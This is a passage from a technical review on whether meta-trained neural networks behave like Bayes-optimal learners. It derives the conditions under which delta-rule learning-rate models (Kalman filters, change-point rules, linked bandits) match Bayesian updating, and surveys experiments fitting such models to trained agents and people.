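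Agarwal and colleagues tested the transformer on sequences longer than those it trained on, to see whether it had learned a rule it could keep applying. Its error rose from 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 to 0.0125 at length 30 and 0.029 at length 50. They take the smooth rise as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works at any position. But the error grew more than 160-fold between lengths 20 and 30, which an exact recursion would not produce. They also trained a version without attention in its top two layers, and its error was only 0.0016 bits at length 20 but 1.79 at length 50. Both networks were nearly Bayesian at the training length, and the large difference between them appeared only on longer sequences.

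Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, used the exact Bayesian predictor under the training prior, which they call "informed Bayes", to calculate in advance how a transformer should behave, including in situations it had not trained on.

In the simplest case, one two-layer transformer trained on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another trained on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. When both then predicted 256 tosses of a coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding exact Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits, with a standard error of 0.015.

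Harder sources had structure that a learner could exploit. In one, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values, and each value followed its own random chain. A learner that uses this structure has to estimate two small tables of probabilities instead of a single 64-by-64 table. In another version, with 16 symbols, the code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence, so the network had to work it out each time. Feder and Urbanke report the gap between the transformer and the exact predictor in bits per symbol. Where the results table gives two numbers, they come from two training runs.

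| Code for the pairs | Layers | Largest gap | Gap after 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every sequence | 2 | 0.124 | 0.004 to 0.009 |
| Same in every sequence | 4 | 0.044 and 0.049 | 0.001 to 0.006 |
| New in every sequence | 2 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.105 and 0.096 |
| New in every sequence | 8 | 0.025 and 0.022 | 0.0024 and 0.0018 |

They then tested the transformer trained on the fixed code outside its training distribution by secretly shuffling the labels. A Bayesian learner with the old prior can never adapt to this, because its prior gives no probability to sources without the pair structure. In one setting, Feder and Urbanke calculated that its loss would stay about 2.24 bits per symbol above that of a predictor that knew the source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's excess loss was almost the same as the exact Bayesian predictor's, at 2.309 and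 2.299 bits per symbol respectively.

The coin networks did not always match the optimal learner. One network, trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, was tested on a coin with a bias of 0.4. The exact Bayesian predictor for its training prior settles on 0.2, and its excess loss stays at 0.151 bits per toss. After 256 tosses the transformer's excess loss was 0.130 bits, which is better than the Bayesian predictor's. Training did little to make the network match that predictor here, because a 0.2 coin produces about 51 heads in 256 tosses, and the 102 or so that a 0.4 coin produces is eight standard deviations away. On the same coin, the network trained on all biases matched its own Bayesian reference to within 0.00001 bits.

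Feder and Urbanke add that matching the loss does not show that a network computes a posterior.

### Architecture and the statistic it must keep

The networks in these studies fell short of the Bayesian answer mainly because their architecture did not suit the task, they trained on an intermediate or large number of tasks drawn from a fixed list, or they had too little capacity or training. Architecture is the clearest cause. Agarwal and colleagues trained four architectures on the same tasks, including an LSTM with 4.8 million parameters. The LSTM's entropy was off by 0.009 bits in the code task, about the same as the transformer's, but by about 0.41 bits in the hidden Markov task, no better than a feedforward network that received the whole sequence at once.

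Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires a learner to remember. In the code task, the learner only has to add each new output to the set of used ones. In the hidden Markov task, it has to recalculate all its probabilities at every step, because the hidden state may have changed. The 14 tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, where LSTMs did well, are of the simpler kind because the sources never change within an episode, so the learner only has to accumulate counts or sums.

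The failure does not necessarily reflect a limit on what an LSTM can represent. Binz and Endres note that recurrent networks can in theory carry out any algorithm, and Agarwal and colleagues say only that theirs did not learn this one under their training procedure.

Mikulik and colleagues tried feedforward networks that received only a fixed number of recent observations. These networks did much worse when that number was small. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode recovered nearly all the lost performance, and on others performance levelled off before that.

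### How many tasks the network trains on

In the experiments so far, nearly every training sequence came from a freshly drawn task. Suppose instead that a researcher draws a list of $M$ coins once, at random, and trains a network only on sequences from those coins. The list is now the task distribution, and the Bayes-optimal learner for it infers which coin on the list produced the sequence. Researchers call this the memorising solution. The generalising solution uses the prior the coins were drawn from, which allows any bias between 0 and 1.

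If the list holds two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the two solutions make similar predictions at first. After one head, the memorising learner gives heads a probability of 0.68 and the generalising learner gives 0.67. After ten heads in a row, they give 0.80 and 0.92. Which prediction is better depends on whether the coin is on the list.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a set of regression weights, which the transformer had to infer from example points. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) repeated the experiment in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*. They report that the transformers followed the memorising solution when the list of training tasks was short and shifted towards the generalising one as the list grew, even though the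 memorising solution remained optimal for the training data.

A network trained on a short list of tasks is close to optimal for its training distribution but does badly on new tasks. Training on a long list makes it better at new tasks, but it is then no longer the optimal learner for the tasks it trained on, which is why the paper's title calls the result non-Bayesian.

The small gain from memorising may help to explain the shift. In Feder and Urbanke's coin experiment, using the two-coin prior saved 2.29 bits over 256 tosses, or about 0.009 bits per toss. Two coins is the shortest list that leaves any uncertainty. A longer list is closer to the full range of biases, so memorising it saves less, and the network has more coins to store. Training could easily stop before the network learns to make so small a saving.

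Aswadi and colleagues repeated the experiment on three kinds of task: linear regression with eight weights, draws from an urn with 12 colours, and random chains over ten states. The urn task came from *In-context learning strategies emerge rationally* (2025), by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, who also compared transformers with memorising and generalising predictors. Aswadi and colleagues varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 65,536 for regression and over smaller ranges for the other two.

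Comparing predictions alone can miss differences between a network and the optimal learner, because different priors can lead to the same prediction. Suppose a regression has two weights and the only observation is an output of 1 for the input (1, 1). A bell-shaped prior and a prior that expects most weights to be exactly zero both give an average of 0.5 for each weight, but the two posteriors have different shapes.

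Their method recovers a network's implied beliefs from the sequences it generates. They give the transformer a sequence of coin tosses and have it generate hundreds more, sampling each from its own predictions. The share of heads in the completed sequence is one estimate of the coin's bias, and repeating the process a thousand times gives a distribution of estimates. If the network's predictions are Bayesian, this distribution is its posterior, because sampling from the posterior predictive step by step is equivalent to drawing a bias from the posterior and then tossing a coin with that bias.

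For a prompt with 5 heads in 32 tosses, the exact posterior under a uniform prior is Beta(6, 28), with a mean of 0.18. The distribution recovered from a transformer trained on coins of all biases closely matched this posterior. With an empty prompt, the recovered distribution was the uniform prior.

On all three task families, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorising to the generalising solution as the number of training tasks grew. On the urn task with prompts of 16 draws, this shift was visible in the recovered posteriors but not in the network's predictions.

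Training time also mattered. With 32 training tasks for regression and urns, and 8 for the random chains, the transformer first approached the generalising solution and later moved to the memorising one. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues had already reported this pattern for regression in 2025. Two copies of a network trained on the same tasks for different lengths of time can therefore behave like Bayesian learners with different priors.

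In one case, a network trained on eight regression tasks received examples from a new one, and the recovered posterior matched neither reference solution. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network really differs from both or whether their method fails in this case. The method assumes, roughly, that the order of the generated observations stops mattering in the long run, and they could not verify this for their networks. They also trained only one network for each setting.

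### Too little capacity

A network with too little capacity can settle on a simpler but still reasonable strategy. Feder and Urbanke observed this with the source whose code changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, their two-layer transformers were 0.143 and 0.134 bits worse than a predictor that knew the source exactly. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pair structure was 0.124 bits worse, and informed Bayes was 0.038 bits worse. The small transformers therefore performed much like a Bayesian learner with a less informative prior. Eight-layer transformers were only 0.040 bits worse, but they had also trained on four times as many sequences, so the improvement could come from size, training or both. For the fixed code, where the training budgets were equal, doubling the number of layers from two to four cut the largest gap by more than half.

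Binz and Endres restricted capacity directly to see whether human-like heuristics would appear. They trained recurrent networks on a two-armed bandit with normally distributed payoffs and ten pulls per game. The training objective included a penalty on the information in the network's weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\left[\log p(\text{targets} \mid w)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\right)$$

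Here $q(w)$ is the distribution over weights that training adjusts, and $p(w)$ is a fixed prior that favours weights near zero and therefore simple functions. The targets are the returns that the network learns to predict for each choice. A large $\beta$ keeps the weights close to the prior, and setting $\beta$ to zero removes this constraint. The constraint limits how complicated a strategy the network can learn, but the number of units, and so the size of its memory, stays the same.

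Binz and Endres described each network's strategy by fitting a regression to its choices, with three inputs calculated from the exact posterior: the difference between the two machines' estimated values, the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and the value difference divided by the total uncertainty. A player who only compares values uses just the first input. An optimistic player, who adds a bonus to the less familiar machine, also uses the second. A Thompson sampler uses the third, so its choices become more random as the total uncertainty grows.

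The most constrained networks mostly compared values. As Binz and Endres relaxed the constraint, the networks lost less reward and their regression weights moved gradually towards those of the unconstrained network. The same architecture and tasks thus produced a range of strategies, and the heuristics of the most constrained networks came from the penalty on complexity.

Binz and Endres then compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 of these games. For 42 of them, the family of constrained networks explained the choices much better than a policy that only compared values. The second-loosest level of constraint fitted 20 people best, but the level just below it fitted no one best, which Binz and Endres could not explain. The family also explained the choices better than Thompson sampling across all participants. That comparison favored the networks, because each person could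 be matched with a different level of constraint, while Thompson sampling was one fixed strategy for everyone.

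## When Bayesian updating is a learning-rate rule

On the 14 tasks that Mikulik and colleagues chose, the trained networks' predictions were almost identical to the exact Bayesian ones, so their estimates also changed as the Bayesian estimates did. On several kinds of task, a delta rule reproduces the Bayesian updates exactly if its learning rate takes the right value at each step, but on others no learning rate can reproduce them.

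A researcher can always calculate a rate after the fact. If an estimate moves from $m$ to $m'$ when the outcome is $r$, the effective learning rate is

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m' - m}{r - m}$$

which exists whenever the outcome differs from the estimate. Almost any learner will look like a delta rule if the rate may be anything at all. The match means more when a simple recipe gives the rate in advance, such as a constant or a formula that uses only the number of past outcomes.

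### A fixed payout probability

Take one machine with a fixed payout probability and a uniform prior. After $n$ pulls and $w$ wins, the posterior mean is $m = (w+1)/(n+2)$. One more outcome $r$, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, adds $r$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator:

$$m' = \frac{w + 1 + r}{n + 3} = \frac{(n+2)\,m + r}{n+3} = m + \frac{1}{n+3}\,(r - m)$$

The last expression is a delta rule with a learning rate of $1/(n+3)$. For the outcomes win, loss, win, starting from 1/2, it gives:

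| Outcome | Prediction error | Learning rate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Loss | −2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Win | +1/2 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

Counting gives the same answer, $(2+1)/(3+2)$ for two wins in three pulls. Both wins produce the same prediction error, but the first moves the estimate by 1/6 and the second by only 1/10, because the estimate rests on more evidence by then.

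To apply the rule, the learner must store the number of trials $n$ along with its estimate $m$. These two numbers hold the same information as the Bayesian learner's counts of wins and losses, since the number of wins is $(n+2)m - 1$. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* uses this to answer critics who find Bayesian models of the mind too demanding, since a delta rule and a trial counter are enough in its task. A delta rule with a constant rate needs no counter, so it keeps no record of how much evidence its estimate is based on.

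The prior sets the first learning rate. A uniform prior is equivalent to two imaginary outcomes, one win and one loss. In general, the rate is one divided by the total number of real and imaginary outcomes, counting the new one, a formula that appears in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*. A learner that expects most machines to pay out about half the time might have a prior equivalent to 20 imaginary outcomes. Its first rate is then 1/21, so a first win moves its estimate from 0.5 to only 0.524.

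This recipe works for the Beta family of priors, to which the uniform prior belongs. With any other prior the rate depends on which outcomes came, as well as how many. After a win, Bayes' rule weights each possible payout probability $\theta$ by $\theta$ itself, so the new mean is $E[\theta^2]/m$. Subtracting $m$ and dividing by the error $1-m$ gives

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{m(1-m)}$$

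and the same algebra for a loss gives the same expression. So at any given point, a Bayesian learner that is estimating one fixed payout probability responds to a win and to a loss at the same rate, whatever its prior. For the list of two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the rate starts at 0.36. After two heads it is 0.11, because the learner is already fairly sure which coin it has. After a head and a tail it is back at 0.36. No schedule based on the number of tosses can produce both.

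### A fixed average

The insect example of Binz and colleagues works in the same way, with lengths in place of wins. The estimate starts at the prior mean of 10 cm. Write $P$ for the variance that expresses the biologist's uncertainty about the species' mean, which starts at 9 (the square of 3 cm), and $\sigma^2$ for the variance between individuals, which is 4. Bayes' rule for normal distributions moves the estimate by a fraction $K$ of the prediction error and then shrinks the uncertainty:

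$$K = \frac{P}{P + \sigma^2}, \qquad P' = (1 - K)\,P$$

Engineers call $K$ the gain, and it does the job of a learning rate.

| Length (cm) | Gain | New estimate (cm) | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.69 | 14.15 | 2.77 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 13.27 | 1.64 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 13.77 | 1.16 |

The biologist could also wait for all three measurements and combine them with the prior at once, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

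$$\frac{10/9 + (16 + 12 + 15)/4}{1/9 + 3/4} = 13.77$$

The two answers agree because the gains fall at the rate that gives every measurement the same final weight. The first measurement enters with a weight of 0.69, and the next two updates multiply that weight by 0.59 and 0.71, which leaves 0.29. The second and third measurements also end at 0.29, so the order of the measurements makes no difference.

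The gain after $n$ earlier measurements is $1/(n + 1 + \sigma^2/P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the variance of the prior. Here the prior counts as 4/9 of a measurement. With no prior, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the estimate is the plain average of the data. Nassar (2012), in *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference*, describes averaging as the best strategy for a monkey predicting how much food a stable site will yield. With the delta rule, the monkey doesn't need to remember every past yield.

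The first gain depends on how the prior variance compares with the noise, and people can learn this. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* (Simoens, Braem and colleagues, 2026), 50 people fished for crabs at six locations around an island. At two locations, the crabs' average position varied widely between visits but individual catches landed close to it, so one catch was nearly enough to find the spot. At two others, the average varied little and the catches were widely scattered. The remaining two were in between. The two variances always had the same sum, so people couldn't tell the kind of location from the first prediction error of a visit. They moved their cage further after that error at the low-noise locations than at the high-noise ones, and their learning rates fell over the ten trials of a visit.

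But they did not follow the Bayesian schedule. Simoens and colleagues fitted three types of model, and the one with Bayesian gains performed worst. A delta rule with a constant rate did better, and the best model started with a separate rate for each location and adjusted it according to the size of recent errors. So people's learning rates can fall, as a Bayesian learner's do, even though a constant rate fits their behaviour better than the Bayesian formula.

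### A drifting average

In a stable world the gain falls towards zero, and a learner with enough data stops learning. That would be a mistake for Nassar's monkey if some foraging sites were slowly becoming richer and others poorer. Suppose the true mean takes a small random step between observations, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. Each step adds $v$ to the learner's uncertainty:

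$$P_{t+1} = (1 - K_t)\,P_t + v$$

The gain formula stays the same, and the procedure is called the Kalman filter. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains that the filter assumes that the drift and noise are both Gaussian and that the drift has a constant variance known to the learner.

Each observation removes some uncertainty and each step of drift adds some, so the two eventually balance. At that point $P$ no longer changes, which means that $KP = v$. The gain formula, rearranged, gives $P = K\sigma^2/(1-K)$. Substituting one into the other leaves

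$$\frac{K^2}{1 - K} = \frac{v}{\sigma^2}$$

The settled value of $K$ depends only on the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. If the ratio is 0.5, $K$ is 0.5, since $K^2/(1-K) = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. If the ratio is 0.1, $K$ is 0.27. Once the filter has settled, it is a delta rule with a constant learning rate. *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* shows that the settled filter is equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner model with the optimal learning rate for that signal.

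The gain settles quickly. With a ratio of 0.1 and the insect prior, it runs 0.69, 0.44, 0.35, 0.31, 0.29, and by the seventh observation it is within 0.01 of its limit, 0.27. A delta rule with a rate fixed at that limit would differ noticeably from the Bayesian learner only in the first few trials. The prior affects only the early gains, and the amount of drift sets the final one. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* accordingly fits the filter with two free parameters, one for the initial learning rate and one for the rate it approaches.

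The calculation assumes that the learner observes an outcome at every step. In a bandit, it sees an outcome only from the machine it pulls. An unpulled machine's average keeps drifting, so the learner's uncertainty about it grows by $v$ on every trial. In the example with a ratio of 0.1, a machine pulled on every trial has a gain of 0.27. If the learner leaves the machine alone for ten trials, the gain on the next pull is 0.58. The estimate still follows a delta rule, but the learning rate depends on how long ago the learner last pulled the machine, so no constant rate can reproduce it.

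A learner may also assume drift where none exists. In the Horizon Task, a bandit game, each machine's average reward stays the same throughout a game. *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* nevertheless models players with a Kalman filter that allows for drift, because assuming drift makes the model give recent rewards too much weight, as people often do. A network trained only on drifting machines would also give recent rewards too much weight on stable ones. Its learning rate would stay well above zero, though the network would be Bayes-optimal for its training tasks.

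### A sudden jump

In a Kalman filter, the size of a prediction error has no effect on the gain, or learning rate, so an error five times as large moves the estimate five times as far. This is right for a world that drifts slowly but wrong for one that is stable for a while and then changes abruptly. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) gives the example of a share price that varies around $10 until a court ruling moves its average to $20. A delta rule with a rate of 0.2 tracks the price well before the ruling, but five days after it the estimate is still about $3.30 too low on average. A higher rate catches up sooner but makes larger errors while the price is stable.

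Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, proposed a delta rule whose rate rises after surprises. In the version that *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives for outcomes between 0 and 300, the rate is

$$\alpha_t = \Omega_t + (1 - \Omega_t)\,\tau_t$$

Here $\Omega_t$ is the probability that the average has just jumped. The other term, $\tau_t$, is the share of the learner's uncertainty about the next outcome that comes from not knowing the average exactly, and it plays the part of the Kalman gain. If a jump has certainly happened, the rate is 1 and the learner starts again from the latest outcome. If it certainly has not, the rate is $\tau_t$. Bayes' rule supplies the probability of a jump by comparing how well the two possibilities explain the outcome $X_t$:

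$$\Omega_t = \frac{H\,U(X_t)}{H\,U(X_t) + (1-H)\,N(X_t)}$$

$H$ is the probability of a jump on each trial, $U$ is the uniform density from 0 to 300, and $N$ is the normal density of the outcome under the learner's current belief.

Suppose the current estimate is 150, outcomes vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10, $\tau$ is 0.2 and $H$ is 0.1. If the next outcome is 155, the probability of a jump is 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.21. If it is 180, the learning rate is 0.42. If it is 200, a jump is almost certain, so the learning rate is 0.997 and the estimate moves nearly all the way to 200.

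How a learner should respond to a surprising outcome depends on what causes surprises in the task. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* compares a task with jumps to one with "oddballs", which are isolated outliers, and derives a different error-driven rule for the second. Suppose the unusual outcomes in the numerical example are oddballs, which carry no information about the average. $\Omega$ is calculated the same way, but the learner should now ignore an outcome to the extent that it looks like an oddball, so the learning rate becomes $(1-\Omega)\tau$. An outcome of 200 then has a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.997. Two Bayesian learners with the same estimate and the same prediction error can therefore have very different learning rates, because they have different priors about what causes unusual outcomes.

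The jump rule is an approximation. Wilson and colleagues show that the exact learner has to consider every possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last jump. For each run length it keeps a separate estimate, updated by a delta rule whose rate falls as the run gets longer. It predicts by averaging these estimates, weighted by the probability of each run length. In the worst case, this amounts to remembering all the past data. Wilson and colleagues' approximation keeps a few run lengths and gives each a delta rule with a fixed rate.

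The single-rate rule summarizes the learner's beliefs with one average and one spread, which loses little in a simple case. Suppose the estimate is 150 and the next outcome is an ambiguous 185. The exact learner now gives a 58% probability to a jump, with an average near 185, and 42% to no jump, with an average near 157. The single-rate learner merges these into one estimate of 173. If the next outcome is 157, the exact learner's estimate moves back to about 159, and that of the single-rate learner, which now has a large $\tau$, moves to about 161.

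### Machines whose payouts are linked

In the bandits so far, an outcome on one machine gave information only about that machine. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* analyses a bandit in which one button wins with probability $s$ and the other with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is uniform between 0 and 1. A win on one button is therefore also evidence that the other is poor, and a loss is evidence that the other is good.

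The derivation recodes a win on the right or a loss on the left as 1, and a loss on the right or a win on the left as 0. Whichever button the player presses, the recoded outcome is 1 with probability $s$, so the problem reduces to estimating the bias of a single coin. The posterior mean of $s$ follows the delta rule with rates 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, and the left button's value is one minus this estimate. The paper proves by induction that the match is exact for every history.

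The equivalence holds for a Rescorla-Wagner rule with one shared estimate $s$, whereas the usual version keeps a separate value for each button. Suppose the right button wins, then the left loses, then the left wins. The shared estimate goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5, which gives final values of 0.60 for the right button and 0.40 for the left. Separate values with the same falling learning rates would end at 0.67 and 0.50. After the first win, the shared rule cuts the left button's value to 1/3, although nobody has pressed it, while the usual rule leaves it at 1/2.

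The same thing happens with partly linked machines. If the mean lengths of two insect species have a correlation of 0.5, a first measurement of 16 cm in one species raises its estimate from 10 to 14.2 cm and the other's from 10 to 12.1 cm. The second species was not measured, so it has no prediction error of its own. A delta rule that updates only the chosen option cannot reproduce this, but one that also uses the error on one option to update the others can, with a separate learning rate for each pair.

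The study behind the derivation also fitted models to 60 people who each played ten blocks of 30 trials. By BIC, the Bayesian learner fit 44 of them best, and a constant-rate rule fit the other 16 best. Both models used the shared estimate, so comparing them could test whether the learning rate falls but not whether these people linked the buttons.

### Reversals and hidden layouts

Now one machine pays out with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, and they swap places with probability 0.1 after each pull. The learner knows these probabilities and only has to work out which machine is currently better. It starts by treating both as equally likely to be the better one, so machine A has a value of 0.5.

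A run of wins on A raises its value to 0.64, 0.70 and then 0.72, where it levels off. The learner knows that A's probability of winning is at most 0.8 and that the machines may swap at any moment, so further wins don't raise its estimate. Each one still produces a prediction error of +0.28, so the effective learning rate is zero. A delta rule with any positive constant learning rate would keep raising the value towards 1.

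Then A loses twice. Its value falls from 0.72 to 0.56 and then to 0.39, at effective rates of 0.22 and 0.30. Machine B's value rises from 0.28 to 0.61, although the player has not touched it. A delta rule that updates only the chosen machine would leave B's value unchanged, so a player using it would leave A only when A's value had fallen far enough.

One number is still a sufficient statistic here, namely the probability that A is the good machine. But the update is not proportional to a prediction error. It takes its simplest form in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two possibilities. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* gives the rule for any source that switches between two states in this way:

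$$L_n = \psi(L_{n-1}, H) + \mathrm{LLR}_n$$

$L$ is the log-odds belief and $\mathrm{LLR}_n$ is the evidence in the latest observation. In the example, a win on A adds $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and a loss subtracts the same amount. The function $\psi$ shrinks the old belief towards zero to allow for a swap, and shrinks it more when swaps are more likely.

When a task has hidden states, a small prediction error can also require a large update. Imagine a game with two equally likely layouts. In the first, machine A pays 3 coins and machine B pays 10. In the second, A pays 4 coins and B takes 10 away. Before any play, A is worth 3.5 coins on average and B is worth 0. If the player tries A and receives 3 coins, the prediction error is only −0.5, but the payout reveals the layout, so the value of B rises from 0 to 10. If A pays 4 coins, the error is +0.5 and the value of B falls to −10. A rule that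 keeps one value per machine and learns only from that machine's errors leaves B at 0 in both cases.

Experiments use less extreme versions of this. In the task in *Doubting what you already know*, three arrows appear on each trial. Only one is relevant, and the relevant one changes from time to time without warning. The optimal learner tracks the probability that each arrow is the relevant one, together with how long ago the last change might have been. Every outcome is evidence about all three arrows.

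### The tasks side by side

In the table, $n$ is the number of earlier outcomes.

| Task | Optimal update | Matching delta rule | How exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payout probability, uniform prior | Add one to the count of wins or losses | Rate $1/(n+3)$ for each machine | Exact |
| Fixed average, normal noise | Weight prior and data by inverse variance | Rate $1/(n+1+\sigma^2/P_0)$ | Exact for the mean |
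| Drifting average, seen on every trial | Kalman filter | Constant rate with $K^2/(1-K) = v/\sigma^2$ | Exact once the gain has settled, close after a few trials |
| Drifting averages, only the chosen machine seen | One Kalman filter per machine | Rate that grows with time since the last pull | Exact, but no constant rate matches |
| Average that jumps | Average over all possible run lengths | Rate that rises after surprises | Approximate |
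| Two machines paying $s$ and $1-s$ | Update one belief about $s$ | Rate $1/(n+3)$ on one shared estimate | Exact, but separate values do not match |
| Good and bad machine that swap | Update the log-odds of which is good | None with a constant rate or separate values | No match |
| Outcomes that reveal a hidden layout | Update the probability of each layout | None with separate values | No match |

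### Equal values and different choices

In all these cases, the learning-rate rule matches Bayesian updating in its estimates, but an optimal bandit player also considers the information a pull would provide. In the two-pull game, a delta rule with the right rate reproduces the Bayesian value estimates for both machines exactly, yet a player who always picks the machine with the higher estimate still makes the worse first pull.

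One machine can be the better choice even when both have the same value. Suppose one machine has won once and lost once, and another has won ten times and lost ten times. Both have a posterior mean of 0.5, so a softmax over values chooses between them at random. With two pulls left, starting with the first machine yields 1.05 wins on average, and starting with the second yields 1.01. The difference comes from the counts, because one more win would raise the first machine's estimate to 0.6 but the second's only to 0.52. The falling-rate rule stores these counts but uses them only to set its learning rate. To play optimally, the learner would also have to use them in its choices.

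The linked buttons are an exception because the recoded outcome has the same distribution whichever button the player presses. The player learns equally much from either, so *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* proves that always pressing the button with the higher expected reward is optimal. A delta rule that matches the Bayesian values therefore also matches the optimal choices in this task. About five of the 60 participants seemed to press the worse button on purpose in the early trials, perhaps to learn more about it, though they would have learned just as much from the better one.

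Two learners can also make the same choices when their value estimates differ. A player of the linked task who always presses the higher-valued button only needs to know whether the estimate of $s$ is above or below one half. After three outcomes, the Bayesian estimate is above one half if at least two of the recoded outcomes were 1. A shared estimate updated with any constant learning rate below 0.38 is on the same side of one half for all eight possible histories, although its value usually differs from the Bayesian one. After longer histories, the two learners can choose differently. For example, after four 1s followed by two 0s, the Bayesian player presses the right button, and a player with a constant rate of 0.3 presses the left.

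## What learning-rate models find in meta-trained agents and in Claude

If a trained network's estimates move as Bayesian estimates do, a delta rule fitted to its choices should give a higher learning rate when payouts keep changing than when they are stable. Several of the researchers who trained the 100-pull bandit network tested this two years later in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018). They trained recurrent networks on a task that neuroscientists had already given to people, froze the weights, and estimated learning rates from the networks' choices alone.

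### A learning rate that follows volatility

The task, from a 2007 experiment by Behrens and colleagues, has two options whose win probabilities add up to one. During a stable stretch of 100 trials, one option wins with probability 0.75 throughout. During a volatile stretch of the same length, the better option wins with probability 0.8, and the two options swap probabilities every 25 trials. The prizes vary in size, and the player sees them before choosing.

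Wang and colleagues trained networks of 48 LSTM units for 40,000 rounds on a similar world, in which the probability of a swap on each trial was either 0 or 0.2 and occasionally changed. The best learning rate differs greatly between the two conditions. In stable training periods, the win probability was 0.25 or 0.75. A Bayesian learner that does not know which of the two applies starts with an effective learning rate of 0.25, which falls towards zero as the learner becomes sure. In volatile periods, the win probability was 0 or 1, so each outcome revealed the current state and the only uncertainty was whether a swap would follow. A learner that knows this values an option at 0.8 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. When a loss follows a win, the prediction error is −0.8 and the estimate falls by 0.6, an effective rate of 0.75.

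To see whether the networks' learning rates changed during a round, the researchers fitted the delta rule to a window of ten consecutive trials, moving the window forward one trial at a time. They pooled the same ten trials across all test rounds with the same order of stretches, because ten choices from one round carry little information about a learning rate. Earlier trials affected the fit only through the running value carried into the window. The researchers also applied the procedure to choices simulated from a delta rule with a fixed rate, to check that it recovered the true rate without bias.

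The fitted rates were higher in volatile stretches than in stable ones, as they had been for the people in the original experiment, and this pattern appeared across eight networks trained from different random seeds. The fitted rates were also orders of magnitude larger than the step size of 0.00005 used to train the networks. The two measure different things, since the step size scales changes to the weights and a fitted rate is the fraction of a prediction error used to update an estimate.

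The researchers ran the same estimate on a Bayesian agent that did inference using the model that generated the training tasks. This agent keeps a table of probabilities and updates it by Bayes' rule. It never applies a learning rate to a prediction error, yet the fit returns a learning rate for it too.

The networks' memory contained information about volatility. The activity of about 37% of the units varied with whether the current stretch was volatile, and a regression on the units' activity could predict the Bayesian agent's volatility estimate in held-out rounds. These results are only correlations, because Wang and colleagues did not disturb the units to see whether the fitted learning rate changed.

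In another simulation from the same paper, a delta rule with one value per action would make the wrong prediction. In the two-step task, each of two first actions leads to a different state with probability 0.8 and to the other action's usual state with probability 0.2, and the state then pays out or does not. If all values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.3, consider a player who takes action A, lands in the state that usually follows B, and wins. A delta rule on first actions raises the value of A to 0.65, so the player should repeat A. A learner that uses the transition probabilities raises the value of the state to 0.65 instead. It then values A at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53 and B at 0.62, so it should switch to B.

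The trained networks showed the second pattern, as rats and people typically do. Prediction errors calculated from the networks' value outputs agreed closely with those of a learner that uses the transition structure (the squared correlation was 0.89) and had almost no relation to those of a learner that ignores it. However, the algorithm that trained the networks ignores the transition structure.

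Wang and colleagues also built a version of the network that received the prediction error as input instead of the reward. It behaved similarly to the original on the volatile bandit, the two-step task and the other tasks.

### Twenty-one models of a drifting bandit

The volatile-bandit analysis used a learning-rate model to describe change over time, but didn't test whether a different kind of model would fit better. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, using a bandit with four machines whose average payoffs drift over 300 trials.

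The researchers first tried 24 network designs and kept the one that lost the least reward, an LSTM with random noise added to its internal computations. Thirty trained copies of this design then played the task that 31 men had played in an earlier experiment. The two groups lost about the same amount of reward overall, but the median network switched machines on 14.5% of trials and the median person on 31.5%.

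Tuzsus and colleagues then fitted 21 models to each player, nine built on the delta rule and twelve on the Kalman filter. The delta rule had one free learning rate, while the Kalman filter had no free learning parameters because the researchers fixed the drift and noise at their true values. With those values, the gain settles at about 0.38 for a machine that the player pulls on every trial and is about 0.72 for one left alone for ten trials. Over those ten trials, the filter also moves its estimate for the machine back towards 50, the centre of the drift, so an estimate of 80 would fall to about 75.

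Each learning rule came with a range of choice rules. The fullest one for the Kalman filter was

$$P(\text{choose } i) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,[\,m_i + \varphi\, s_i + \rho\, H_i\,]\big)$$

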